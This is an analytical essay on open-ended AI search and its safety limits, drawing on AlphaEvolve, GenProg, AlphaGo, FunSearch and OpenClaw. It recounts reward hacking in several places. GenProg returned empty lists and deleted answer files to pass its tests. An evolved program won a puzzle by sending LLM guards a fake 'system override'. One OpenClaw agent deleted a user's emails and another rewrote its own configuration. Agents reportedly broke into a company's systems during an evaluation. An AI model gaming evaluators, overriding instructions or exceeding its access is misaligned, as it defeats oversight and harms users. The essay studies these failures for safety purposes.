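An implausible score is a good reason to inspect the evaluator, but sometimes the designers are the ones who are wrong. One of the problems that Georgiev and colleagues studied compares the roots of a polynomial, where it equals zero, with its critical points, where its slope is zero. For polynomials of degree 5 whose roots add up to zero, a simple version asks for the smallest constant α such that

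sum of (critical points)⁴ ≤ α × sum of (roots)⁴

(For complex numbers, the fourth powers are those of their absolute values.) The researchers could prove that α = 3/5 works and believed nothing smaller would. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that rule out smaller values. To their surprise, its results indicated that α could be as low as 19/35, or about 0.543.

The limiting case is easy to check by hand. Its roots are 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2, which add up to zero, and its critical points are 3, 1, −2 and −2. The fourth powers of the critical points add up to 114 and those of the roots add up to 210, so α must be at least 114/210 = 19/35. The researchers' figure of 3/5 would be the best possible only if all five roots could have the same absolute value. They had overlooked that five real numbers with the same absolute value can't add up to zero unless they are all zero.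 They published the corrected inequality as a conjecture, and another mathematician later proved it.

To an outsider, this looked much like a failed search because AlphaEvolve had not produced the polynomials the researchers expected. An explanation of the number settled whether the search had failed, because people could check that explanation without the evaluator.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

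Search programs were finding loopholes long before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers whose evolutionary programs had surprised them. One is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. Researchers gave it a sorting program with a bug and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to always return an empty list, which passed the test because it contains no numbers out of order.

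The test had left out half of the definition. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same numbers as the input. People can easily forget to write down the second condition because it is so obvious to them, but a computer can check it as easily as the first.

These are anecdotes that researchers chose to share, so they show that such loopholes occur but not how often. The problem is probably not limited to language models, because GenProg's random edits and simple selection were enough to find a loophole.

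### Language models inside the evaluator

Language models can create new loopholes when they are part of the test. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write programs that question other models. In one game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could question a cheap language model that had access to the function but had instructions not to reveal it. AlphaEvolve's best programs relied on questions that led this model to reveal the function while explaining its answer. The researchers then restricted the replies to "yes" and "no". This stopped the model from revealing the function in its explanations, but it still often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions.

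They also invented a logic puzzle with three doors, hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110. Cheap language models played three guards: one who always told the truth, one who always lied, and one who told the truth only about the first door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. The strategy averaged only $83, because the models made mistakes on questions of the form "If I asked you this, would you say yes?"

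Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later versions tried to override the guards' instructions. One earned $98 by asking the guard to answer as if it were the truthful one. The version that earned the full $110 announced a fake system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth from then on. The evaluator had marked down a correct solution, but it gave top marks to this one, which bypassed the puzzle. The programs all stayed within the setup, which let them send a guard any question in English, including questions that changed how the guards behaved.

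### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof assistant such as Lean removes many of these gaps. People write a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted part of the program checks every step. Lean would not accept that −sin²(πx) is never negative just because it is zero at the whole numbers. A search that gets credit only for proofs that Lean accepts can't gain from rounding errors or missing test cases, unless Lean has a bug.

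This protection isn't always available. Georgiev and colleagues point out that AlphaProof could translate the proof about three-dimensional Kakeya sets only because Lean's mathematical library already contained every step it needed.

Lean also checks only the statement that people give it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. For example, "n − 1 is less than n" is false for n = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they have no negatives and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. Similarly, Lean defines division by zero to give zero. These conventions are convenient, but a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one without anyone noticing.

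A mismatch can also come from the original wording, as happened in late 2025 with number 124 on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Take the bases 3, 4 and 7, for which

1/(3 − 1) + 1/(4 − 1) + 1/(7 − 1) = 1

The problem is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of 3, distinct powers of 4 and distinct powers of 7, and whether the same is true for any other bases d whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. Aristotle, a proof-finding system from the company Harmonic, produced a proof that passed Lean's checks. But it was for a version of the problem in which 1 counts as a power of every base.

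That version is easy. The powers, listed in order, are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. By a known theorem, every whole number is a sum of terms from such a list if no term exceeds the total of the earlier ones by more than 1. The powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these bounds over all the bases gives at least x − 1, so the condition holds.

Without the 1s, the total falls short by the number of bases, and the argument fails. Erdős and three colleagues asked about this harder version in a 1996 paper, adding the condition that the bases share no common factor. Aristotle's proof doesn't settle that version. Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle's proof was valid, and Lean checked it correctly, but someone had to compare the formal statement with the problem's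 history to see that the proof answered an easier question.

### What the search can touch

How much harm a loophole can do depends on how far the system's actions can reach. AlphaZero can output only legal moves, but even in a board game, safety depends on the software around the game. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved player opened with a move extremely far away. The opposing programs tried to expand their stored boards to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the game. A board with fixed edges would have ruled out that move.

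FunSearch and AlphaEvolve output programs, and people have to isolate these from the evaluator's own data as well as from other files and networks. In another GenProg experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test, as the researchers had written it, then gave every candidate a perfect score. Write-protecting the files would have prevented this, but a better definition of the correct answer would not have.

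A general AI agent may have web access, accounts and a command line, even when its task is narrow. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July. A precise scoring rule can't by itself prevent such actions, because it only determines how much credit a result receives. An agent's access depends on the permissions people give it and on how well the surrounding software enforces them.

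## Is search inside a fixed domain open-ended?

Researchers disagree about whether search inside a fixed domain is open-ended, partly because they define the term differently. Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its products stay hard to predict while still teaching an observer something, so they count AlphaGo. Other researchers use the term for systems that keep producing new kinds of things, and a search with fixed rules fits that definition less well.

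### Novelty and learnability

Hughes and colleagues imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what will come later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing only the first t products, and let E stand for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, some T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

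In words, an observer who stops learning at any point will always meet products that are harder to predict than the ones before. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

The conditions are easy to check if the error is T − t. An observer who has seen 10 products has an error of 10 for product 20 and 20 for product 30, so the system is novel. After the observer sees five more products, the error for product 20 falls to 5, so the system is also learnable.

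A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition because later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Suppose each picture has 1,000 dots, and each dot is black or white with equal chance. A viewer who has learned these odds assigns every picture a probability of 1 in 2^1,000, so the viewer's prediction error is 1,000 bits both for the next picture and for one a year from now. The noise is still learnable, because watching improves a viewer's estimate of the odds.

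Now suppose someone keeps switching the television to random channels, each showing an unrelated pattern. A new channel may surprise the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help the viewer predict it, so the sequence is not learnable. The definition therefore excludes novelty that is merely random.

The answer also depends on the observer. If someone already knew perfect play in Go and judged AlphaZero by how well it did against that play, no version of AlphaZero would seem novel. An average player would find AlphaZero novel earlier in its training than an expert would, but would later stop learning from it because its style had become too unusual to imitate.

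### Why AlphaGo counts as open-ended and narrow

Hughes and colleagues treat AlphaGo's products as the policies, or complete ways of choosing moves, that it had at successive stages of training. They consider these policies novel because AlphaGo kept finding ones that could beat even people who had learned from its earlier play, and learnable because professionals improved by studying Go programs.

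The evidence for learnability is indirect. Hughes and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues for the claim that people can win more often against AlphaGo by learning from it, but that study scored moves from professionals' games. It didn't test whether seeing AlphaGo's earlier policies made its later ones easier to predict, which the definition requires. Hughes and colleagues point out that researchers could measure this directly by asking people to make predictions.

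They call AlphaGo narrow because this kind of self-play can't by itself produce science or technology that combines ideas from different fields. They also think its narrowness helped, because the rules of Go make the search for novel and learnable policies tractable. People find the results novel and learnable "largely because it was humans who invented the game".

The point about tractability seems right, since useful novelty is easy to recognise in a game with few kinds of move and a clear winner. The explanation for learnability is less certain. Go players have terms such as "shoulder hit" that help them describe a new move. But people invented chess too, and McGrath and colleagues still could not explain most of what they found in the later layers of AlphaZero's network.

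Sheth and colleagues adopt the same definition but describe open-ended AI as having no fixed objective. AlphaGo had a fixed objective, which was to win. Neither condition in the definition mentions objectives, so a search with a fixed objective can meet both. Arguments that assume open-ended systems lack a fixed objective therefore don't necessarily apply to every system that meets the definition.

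### When the novelty stops

Hughes and colleagues call a system infinitely open-ended if it meets both conditions however long the observer watches, and finitely open-ended if it meets them only up to some time horizon. (The formula needs a looser reading in the finite case, because the last product before the horizon has no successor.)

Their example of a finite horizon is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on the variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. They expect the same of POET, which trains agents alongside evolving terrains, once its agents can solve every possible terrain.

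They also include FunSearch among their examples of open-ended systems. Its best run on the 3,003-string problem reached an obvious end when it found a complete set, because no larger set of that kind exists. FunSearch could have gone on writing different programs, but none would have scored higher.

Go has a similar limit. If the rules forbid repeating a position, the game is finite and perfect play exists, so no program can improve forever. Once AlphaGo stops improving, whether its play is still novel to an observer depends on what the observer tries to predict.

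If the observer predicts results, novelty ends when later versions stop getting better results against the same player. A professional who stopped learning might lose 99 per cent of games to one version, 99.9 per cent to the next and 99.99 per cent to the one after that. These small increases satisfy the formula for novelty, though the professional would hardly notice them.

An observer who predicts moves can still see changes after the results have settled. McGrath and colleagues found that separately trained copies of AlphaZero preferred different replies to the Ruy Lopez, although many players consider the replies equally good. A program that drifted at random between equally good moves would resemble a television that keeps changing channels, because its past choices would not help an observer predict the next. If it cycled through the same few styles, an observer could learn the cycle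 and then find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that an agent can keep learning forever by cycling through a set of strategies without accumulating novelty.

AlphaGo's novelty, as Hughes and colleagues define it, therefore probably wouldn't last long after its play stopped improving. This is inferred from their definition, since they give no measurements of AlphaGo's novelty after such a plateau. Go could still have more to discover at that point. KataGo's self-play missed the weakness in its large rings, and Hughes and colleagues accept that an open-ended system need not explore its whole space.

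### Three grades of novelty

The main opposing view is that a search with fixed rules can produce only one grade of novelty, however much it produces. This view draws on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) summarises her three types. Exploratory creativity finds new and valuable things within a space of ideas, combinational creativity joins features of existing things, and transformational creativity changes the rules that define the space, so that people can have thoughts that were previously inconceivable. Boden considers transformational creativity the source of the most radical surprises.

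*Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar scale. It starts from an observer's model of how a system behaves and a meta-model that supplies the concepts for building such models. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) renames the grades on that scale and illustrates them with creatures that evolve in a simulation.

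| Taylor's term | Banzhaf and colleagues' term | Closest term in Boden | What the observer must change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | Variation | Exploratory | Nothing | A limb of a new length |
| Expansive | Innovation | Combinational | The model | Legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | Emergence | Transformational | The meta-model | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

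Taylor counts unending variation as open-ended, because a space of fixed size may still be too large for any process to exhaust. Banzhaf and colleagues do not. If a Go program produces only variation, it is open-ended by Taylor's definition but not by theirs.

### Where move 37, the swap move and the cap set belong

If the model consists only of the formal rules, all three results are exploratory. Move 37 put a stone on an empty point, the swap move was part of a sequence of permitted instructions, and the cap set was one of the 2^6,561 possible collections of points in dimension 8. Any result of such a search would be exploratory by this standard, because the program could produce only what the rules allow.

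The classification is more informative if the model represents what experts believed before the result. Go players had the concept of a shoulder hit, but their working rule was to play it closer to the edge. They had to change that rule to account for Move 37, but they didn't need a new concept, so the move is either an expansive novelty or an unusual exploratory one. It's hard to say which, because nobody has written down an agreed model of what Go players believed in 2016.

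The swap move is a clearer case of expansive novelty. The usual model of a branch-free sorting routine is a list of comparators, which rearrange numbers without losing any. The last two steps of AlphaDev's routine can lose a number if the first comparator hasn't run, so they aren't a pair of comparators. AlphaDev could find them because it worked with individual instructions, while a search limited to lists of comparators could not have. The ideas needed to explain the result, minimums and maximums, were already familiar.

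The 512-point set also went beyond the previous record's method of combining smaller cap sets. But it is expansive at most, because the researchers could describe it by counting non-zero digits and matching pairs of positions, and it resembled the known Hill cap.

None of the three introduced a basic concept that experts lacked. The closest thing to a transformational step came when the researchers noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's admissible sets and rewrote its skeleton. That changed the rules of the search, but people made the change, and it only narrowed the search to sets with the symmetry.

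The grade can also depend on when the observer updates the model. AlphaDev's copy move, like the swap move, leaves out a value that earlier comparisons have made irrelevant. Banzhaf and colleagues' scheme uses the current model, so an observer who had already added this trick to the model would class the copy move as variation. Taylor compares every novelty with the observer's initial model, so he would still call the move expansive.

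### Can fixed rules produce new concepts?

Taylor's account of biology is a strong reply to the view that fixed rules allow only one grade of novelty, because if fixed laws ruled out transformational novelty, they would rule it out for life too. The laws of physics and chemistry did not change when animals evolved flight or vision. Those possibilities were always there, but the observer's model had to expand to include them.

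The same can happen in software. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. People who watch it soon talk about "gliders", patterns that travel across the grid, although the code mentions only cells. *Open-Endedness* (Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues, 2016), a summary by four of the longer paper's authors, treats gliders as a case of emergence.

They still think that a simulation with fixed code probably can't produce such novelty continually. The code cannot directly use a glider as a component, because it has no representation of one. Someone outside must notice the glider and write it into the code, unless the simulation can recognise new structures and generate code for them itself. They leave open how to build such a simulation.

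The systems in the earlier sections do part of this. AlphaZero's training changes the network that guides its next search, so a pattern that helps it win can affect where it looks later. FunSearch puts successful programs into its prompts, so the language model can build on a trick in one of them. In both cases the results change how the search proceeds, but not the rules of the game or the evaluator.

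A language of programs also has an advantage over a board game. Taylor distinguishes between parts that merely add up and parts that gain new functions when combined. Batteries joined in a row produce only a higher voltage, but instructions and subroutines joined in the right order can form an algorithm that does something none of them does alone. He argues that this second kind of combination can lead directly to expansive or transformational novelty.

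The search may still produce only one type of output. A FunSearch program for cap sets could contain a new mathematical idea, but the skeleton that calls the program would use only the priorities it returns. Mathematicians would learn of the idea only if someone read the program.

An expressive language alone doesn't make search open-ended. Tierra's self-copying programs consisted of machine instructions, but Taylor describes their environment as very impoverished. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) reports that most artificial-life systems soon stop producing anything qualitatively new, and that none had stayed interesting enough to make its researcher unwilling to turn it off.

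Taylor's explanation is that physical things have many properties at once. A body part that evolved for one purpose may happen to work for another and open up a new way of living. A Go stone, by contrast, has only the properties that the rules give it. One remedy he suggests is to give software access to internet resources, such as new data sources for share-trading programs. This would loosen the bounds on both reach and expression.

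### Must a finite space run out?

A finite system with fixed rules and no randomness must eventually repeat itself if nothing outside affects it. If it has eight possible states, for example, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps. Each state always leads to the same next state, so the system then repeats the same sequence forever.

The argument also applies to Hughes and colleagues' definition if the system has no randomness and the observer stops learning and makes the same prediction for every later product. Each possible product then has a fixed prediction error. If the number of possible products is finite, one of those still to come has the largest error. Nothing after it can be less predictable, so the system can't be infinitely open-ended.

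In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), Adams, Zenil and colleagues studied the repetition argument using cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. A closed row of *w* cells has 2^*w* states, so it must repeat within 2^*w* steps. Adams and colleagues call part of a larger system unbounded if it runs longer than this without repeating, and innovative if it follows a sequence of states that no closed row with a fixed rule could produce.

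They then let the rule for one row, the "organism", change over time. In one version, the changes depended on the organism's state and rule and on a second row, its "environment". With an organism of seven cells, about 1.1 per cent of sampled runs met both conditions when the environment was the same size as the organism, and 5.3 per cent did when the environment was two and a half times as large. When the rule changed at random instead, the share fell from 7.4 per cent with three cells to less than 0.001 per cent with seven.

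Adams and colleagues conclude that unbounded behaviour requires an outside environment and rules that change. But in the version without randomness, the organism and its environment together form a finite system with fixed rules, so the environment delays repetition but can't prevent it. Their published percentages cover only organisms of three to seven cells, and their definitions don't depend on whether anything valuable appeared.

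A finite system can take so long to run out of new states that the limit makes no practical difference. A closed row of 100 cells has about 1.3 × 10^30 states. At a billion steps a second, visiting them all would take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A neural network with only a million adjustable numbers of 32 bits each has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, a figure with more than nine million digits. Taylor therefore cares about what he calls effective open-endedness, producing enough novelty within a realistic time, rather than the theoretical kind that never ends.

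But a large number of states doesn't guarantee lasting novelty. Most of the ordinary automata that Adams and colleagues examined repeated far sooner than the limit, and AdA levelled off after a month despite its 25 billion task variants. For the programs in this report, the evaluator's maximum, the search method and the observer's ability to learn are likely to limit novelty long before the space runs out.

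Some narrow domains are infinite. The largest known cap set in dimension 8 can be improved on only a limited number of times, because the space has 6,561 points. But there is no highest dimension, and Hametner and Tyrrell's proof means that finite cap sets can keep improving the lower bound on the growth constant forever under the same rules. An endless series of such improvements might count as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' formula, but Banzhaf and colleagues would presumably call most of them variation.

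### What computability adds

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study systems with infinitely many possible states. They assume a system is deterministic and a computer could work out each state from the one before. They define open-endedness as growth in complexity, so their results depend on how they measure complexity.

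By some common measures, a program that lists 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on is open-ended, because it eventually reaches numbers of any complexity. Three other measures are meant to exclude such trivial cases by giving low scores to both random and very regular strings, such as a million coin tosses or a million zeros. One of these, sophistication, is roughly the amount of meaningful structure in an object. In a strong form of open-endedness, complexity keeps reaching new heights and never drops back significantly.

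They show that strongly open-ended systems must be undecidable, which here means that no program can correctly identify all the times at which the system has adapted to its environment. If such a program existed, the complexity of the adapted states would keep falling back to low values. They also give an example of a strongly open-ended system, based on a proposal by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which shows that such systems are possible.

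The theorem doesn't apply directly to AlphaGo or AlphaDev, whose search spaces are finite, so a computer could in principle answer any question about them by checking every possibility. But when programs can have unlimited length and running time, no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. FunSearch avoided this problem by stopping each cap set program after 30 seconds, so it also missed any good program that needed longer.

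The theorem is about predicting when a strongly open-ended system will adapt, so it does not imply that people cannot put limits on the system. For example, a computer can block a program's access to the network without predicting what the program would have sent.

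## What do these cases show about putting bounds on open-ended search?

Blocking a program's access to the network limits what it can do while it runs, but doesn't determine what it will produce or what people will do with the product. Ecoffet and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether the products are safe, and they see a fundamental tension between control and creativity in open-ended search.

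### Why open-ended search is hard to steer

AlphaDev's designers wanted short, correct routines, so they rewarded them directly. In an open-ended search, designers can only set up conditions that they hope will eventually lead to something they want. Ecoffet and colleagues compare these designers to people who regulate an economy or allocate research funds.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which they imagine someone started in order to produce a beneficial intelligence. Natural selection favoured only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. It also gave people desires that can work against reproduction, as when they use birth control. The designer's wishes, the rewards in the process and the aims of the resulting creatures can therefore all differ. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that this has benefits as well as dangers, since much of what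 people value, such as justice and intellectual life, exists because people pursue more than reproduction.

Attempts to steer living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did serious ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. Control seems to depend heavily on whether people can inspect the results and select among them along the way, as the fox breeders could by choosing the parents of every generation. Nobody could take the toads back after releasing them.

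Ecoffet and colleagues also imagine two research communities. In one, scientists follow any interest they like and share everything they find, which might spread discoveries better kept secret, such as more effective weapons. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and tell one another, and they seem likely to make much less progress.

This is a metaphor, and the programs in this report don't fit either community well. FunSearch's designers fixed the subject and the score, as a central agency might, but left the language model free to write any priority function. They also limited sharing by keeping ten islands of programs apart, to help the search. Restrictions on topics, methods and communication can have different effects, so placing a system on a single scale from free to controlled isn't very informative.

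### The impossible triangle

Sheth and colleagues describe the tension as an "impossible triangle" of safety, speed and novelty. Safety means keeping to constraints and avoiding harm, speed is the rate at which a system generates new products, and novelty is how original those products are.

They claim that no system can maximize all three corners of the triangle at once, which is plausible because checking a product takes time and some original products are dangerous. They also make a much stronger claim, that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. This can be true only of a system with no waste left to remove. For example, if 990 of every 1,000 candidates are duplicates, a rule that blocks duplicates leaves more time for both new candidates and safety checks.

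Restricting FunSearch to symmetric sets saved enough search time to make up for the useful candidates it excluded, but the researchers added the restriction to make the search easier, not for safety. A rule that blocks dangerous candidates might remove many useful ones without saving any time.

Sheth and colleagues illustrate the triangle with OpenClaw, software that lets an AI agent act on a user's behalf. It reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. OpenClaw's growth outpaced its safety work, but this doesn't show that the trade-off was unavoidable. Showing that would require comparing OpenClaw with a version whose developers had checked the skills first, to see how much the checks reduced its usefulness.

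Some sceptics think that constraints would either fail or destroy the benefits of open-ended search. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad constraints on development. That policy is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' factual claim, and if the sceptics are right, early analysis will only show sooner that they are.

### Stanley and Lehman on fixed objectives

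Joel Lehman, one of Ecoffet's co-authors, had earlier written *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) with Kenneth Stanley. They argue that a fixed objective is a poor guide to ambitious discoveries, because the steps that lead to them often don't look like progress.

Suppose a robot in a maze earns points for being close to the exit, and a dead end lies just behind the exit wall. The robot will enter the dead end and stay there, because every way out first takes it further from the exit. A robot that earned points for reaching new places would soon leave. Ecoffet and colleagues give a similar example from research. For many years the AI community did not recognise the potential of deep neural networks, so a programme that backed only the methods that looked most promising at the time might have dropped them.

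AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch all found new things while pursuing fixed objectives. This doesn't refute Stanley and Lehman, because the objectives gave useful feedback along the way. A self-play program faces an opponent about as strong as itself, so better play soon leads to more wins. A slightly larger cap set earns a slightly higher score. When AlphaEvolve's score for touching cylinders didn't reward partial progress, people replaced it with one that did.

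Some of the evidence supports Stanley and Lehman. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, a method that didn't favour high-scoring programs often did as well as an evolutionary search. FunSearch's most fruitful discovery, the symmetry in its admissible sets, earned no points, but people followed it up because they found it interesting. So a fixed objective can lead to surprises when partial progress is a good guide, and Stanley and Lehman are mainly concerned with goals for which it isn't.

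Their argument is also about objectives, which reward movement in one direction, while a safety constraint only rules out certain parts of the search space. A constraint can still exclude more than it seems to. Suppose a search starts from 000 and changes one digit at a time, and the best string is 111. If designers forbid every string with exactly two 1s, they remove only three of the eight strings, but the search can no longer reach 111, which they didn't mean to forbid.

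Similarly, in matrix multiplication, mathematicians derived the final scheme with 48 products, which doesn't need complex numbers, from an AlphaEvolve scheme that uses them. A rule against complex numbers would have blocked the AlphaEvolve scheme, though it would have allowed the final one.

### From the narrow cases to safety constraints

The argument that the narrow cases support begins with two premises:

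1. AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaDev and FunSearch ran under strict limits on what they could express and what counted as success, and had little contact with anything outside their task.
2. At least one of them made a surprising discovery.
3. Therefore, some strict limits are compatible with surprising discovery.

This argument is sound, and one good case is enough to support it. FunSearch's symmetry is such a case, because FunSearch's designers did not foresee it. But the conclusion is weak, because it refutes only the claim that strict limits always prevent surprises, which few people would defend.

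A much more interesting conclusion is that safety constraints need not defeat the open-ended searches that people want to run. To reach it, one has to add several premises:

4. The published cases give a fair picture of what happens under strict limits.
5. What holds for a search with a fixed objective also holds for one without.
6. People can define and enforce a limit on harm about as well as the rules of Go.
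7. The search can try bad candidates without hurting anyone.
8. Products that stay within the limits are safe for people to use.
9. Therefore, safety constraints need not defeat open-ended search.

Someone about to start a new search needs some reason to expect that this search, with these constraints, will turn out well. A single open-ended search that was both safe and inventive isn't enough for that. It would prove the conclusion only if "need not" is read as a bare possibility, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the published cases were typical.

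### Chosen domains and missing failures

The published cases are probably not typical. Researchers chose games, sorting and combinatorics partly because a computer can score a candidate quickly. Success under such favourable conditions is weak evidence of how search would perform in domains such as medicine, where a single test may take months.

The best reply is that Georgiev and colleagues also reported AlphaEvolve's failures, and it still did well on most of their 67 problems. But all 67 were mathematical problems that a program could score. These results show that such a search works widely in mathematics, but they are far from showing that it works elsewhere.

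Failed searches are also easy to miss. Davis, for example, learned of the FunSearch team's unsuccessful attempt with reinforcement learning only because he asked. If research teams tried strictly limited searches in 40 domains, got surprising results in 4, and published only those, readers would see four successes and no failures, although the real success rate was one in ten.

The missing failures aren't necessarily evidence against limits, however. The other 36 searches might have failed without limits too, because the problems were too hard or the methods too weak. One would have to run the same search with looser limits to show that the limits were at fault. In the few experiments that come close to this, some limits helped and others hurt.

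### Directed search and open-ended search

Whether lessons from directed search apply to open-ended search depends on how "open-ended" is defined. Hughes and colleagues' definition includes AlphaGo, so under it there is hardly any gap between the two. Sheth and colleagues even treat FunSearch as open-ended AI, and use it as an example of how much computation such AI can waste, since it needed about a million iterations to find a useful bin-packing rule.

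But Sheth and colleagues' case for worrying about open-ended systems relies on those systems having no fixed objective, and AlphaGo and FunSearch each have one. They point out that a fixed reward helps people predict a system's behaviour, because high-reward results are more likely than low-reward ones. People could predict that AlphaGo would try to win, even though they couldn't predict its 37th move. They can't make even that prediction about an open-ended system without a fixed objective. AlphaGo therefore can't show that people can limit systems whose direction they don't know.

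Tierra is better evidence. It was an open-ended search that ran entirely inside a simulation, which strictly limited its reach, and it still produced parasites that its designer had not written.

Tierra eventually stopped producing surprises, though. Taylor argues that such systems need a richer environment, perhaps one that includes internet resources. If he is right, the isolation that makes them safe may also be why they run out of novelty. A richer simulation might solve this while keeping them isolated.

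### Fencing in a subject and keeping out harm

A program can instantly check whether a move in Go is legal, but nobody has written one that can reliably tell whether a piece of advice is harmful. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that the answer may depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. They expect safety to become harder to define as systems work in more general and open-ended settings.

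Designers can use an approximate test of harm instead, but such tests can fail more often in a search than their error rates suggest. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are harmful and a filter misses one harmful candidate in 10,000. In a search with a million candidates, 10,000 are harmful and the filter misses one on average. This estimate assumes that the search finds the filter's mistakes only by chance. If the harmful candidates that the filter misses score well, the search will generate more like them, just as AlphaEvolve concentrated on flaws in its evaluators.

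The best reply is that designers don't have to define harm exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss conservative limits, which guarantee safety but also exclude some safe things. Sheth and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a search close to behaviour already known to be safe.

A limit on how far a search can go from what people know is very different from the rules of a game. Suppose each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the search may change at most three digits of a known safe string. That leaves 166,751 candidates out of about 1.27 × 10^30, and they are the least original ones because they all resemble something familiar. The rules of Go, by contrast, exclude illegal moves whether or not they are original, and they allowed move 37 even though people almost never play such a move. The cases in this report therefore provide no evidence that a search can still make surprising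 discoveries when its designers keep it close to what people know.

People can let the search reach more strings by moving the boundary. If they check each promising string and add the safe ones to the approved set, the search can start again from those. It could get from any string of 100 digits to any other in at most 34 rounds, if people approve every string on the way. This makes the search slower, as we would expect from the triangle, and it works only if people can judge each new step.

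A safety limit also differs from the rules of Go in how it is enforced. AlphaZero's simulator determines which moves are legal, and nothing in training can change it. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and lost the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails. Another OpenClaw agent reportedly set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, which people noticed only two weeks later. In both cases the limit was text that the system could lose or change. Designers can avoid this by putting the limit in separate software, such as by giving the agent an email account without permission to delete anything. That works well for emails, but no list of permissions can cover every kind of harm.

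The narrow searches could also fail safely. AlphaDev tried millions of programs, and nearly all of them were useless, but a wrong sorting routine does no harm in a test. A robot that tries a bad movement, however, can break itself or injure someone. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term "selective discovery" for the problem of finding the good parts of a space without ever trying the catastrophic ones. Searching in a simulation makes failures safe again, but the real world can differ from the simulation in ways that matter. Go doesn't have this problem, because the simulator contains the whole game.

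### Harmful products from narrow searches

A search can stay within all its limits and still produce something dangerous. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) announced a paper about such a search, which the King's academic Filippa Lentzos co-wrote. Researchers used a program that normally helps design drugs to search for toxic molecules instead.

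According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the program generated tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make or test any of the molecules, and they withheld operational details. The result shows that people can easily redirect such a search, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the new candidates are.

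The program was narrow in all the ways this report has discussed. It could only describe molecules, its score was a number, and the danger didn't depend on access to files, networks or people. Its products could still do harm because a molecule, unlike a Go move, can have physical effects outside the computer.

Drug design is not a formal domain, since a computer can only estimate whether a molecule is toxic. But a discovery in a formal domain can be harmful too. Finding the two prime factors of a number is pure arithmetic, and anyone can check an answer such as 8,051 = 83 × 97 by multiplying. A fast way to factor very large numbers would break much of the encryption that protects online communication, because the factors it found would be correct.

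Go is therefore a misleading model for safety. AlphaGo's surprising moves were harmless mainly because of what people use Go moves for, not because the rules are strict.

This also affects how to read Sheth and colleagues' argument about unpredictability. They define the estimated risk of a future product A at time t as

R(A) = E[h(A) | M]

where h(A) is the harm the product would do and M is what an observer has learned by time t. A product counts as acceptably safe if R(A) is no greater than some threshold. Their concern is that one product can pass this test while a later one exceeds the threshold, so approving a system once doesn't make its later products safe.

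That is correct, but novelty alone doesn't imply it. Moves in a game can become harder and harder to predict while h stays at zero, and even a predictable product of drug design can have a large h. Unpredictability mainly matters when some of the possible products are dangerous and people can't recognise them before use. A strict bound on reach would not remove that danger, because people run the search to take its products out and use them.

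### STEM AI and bounded services

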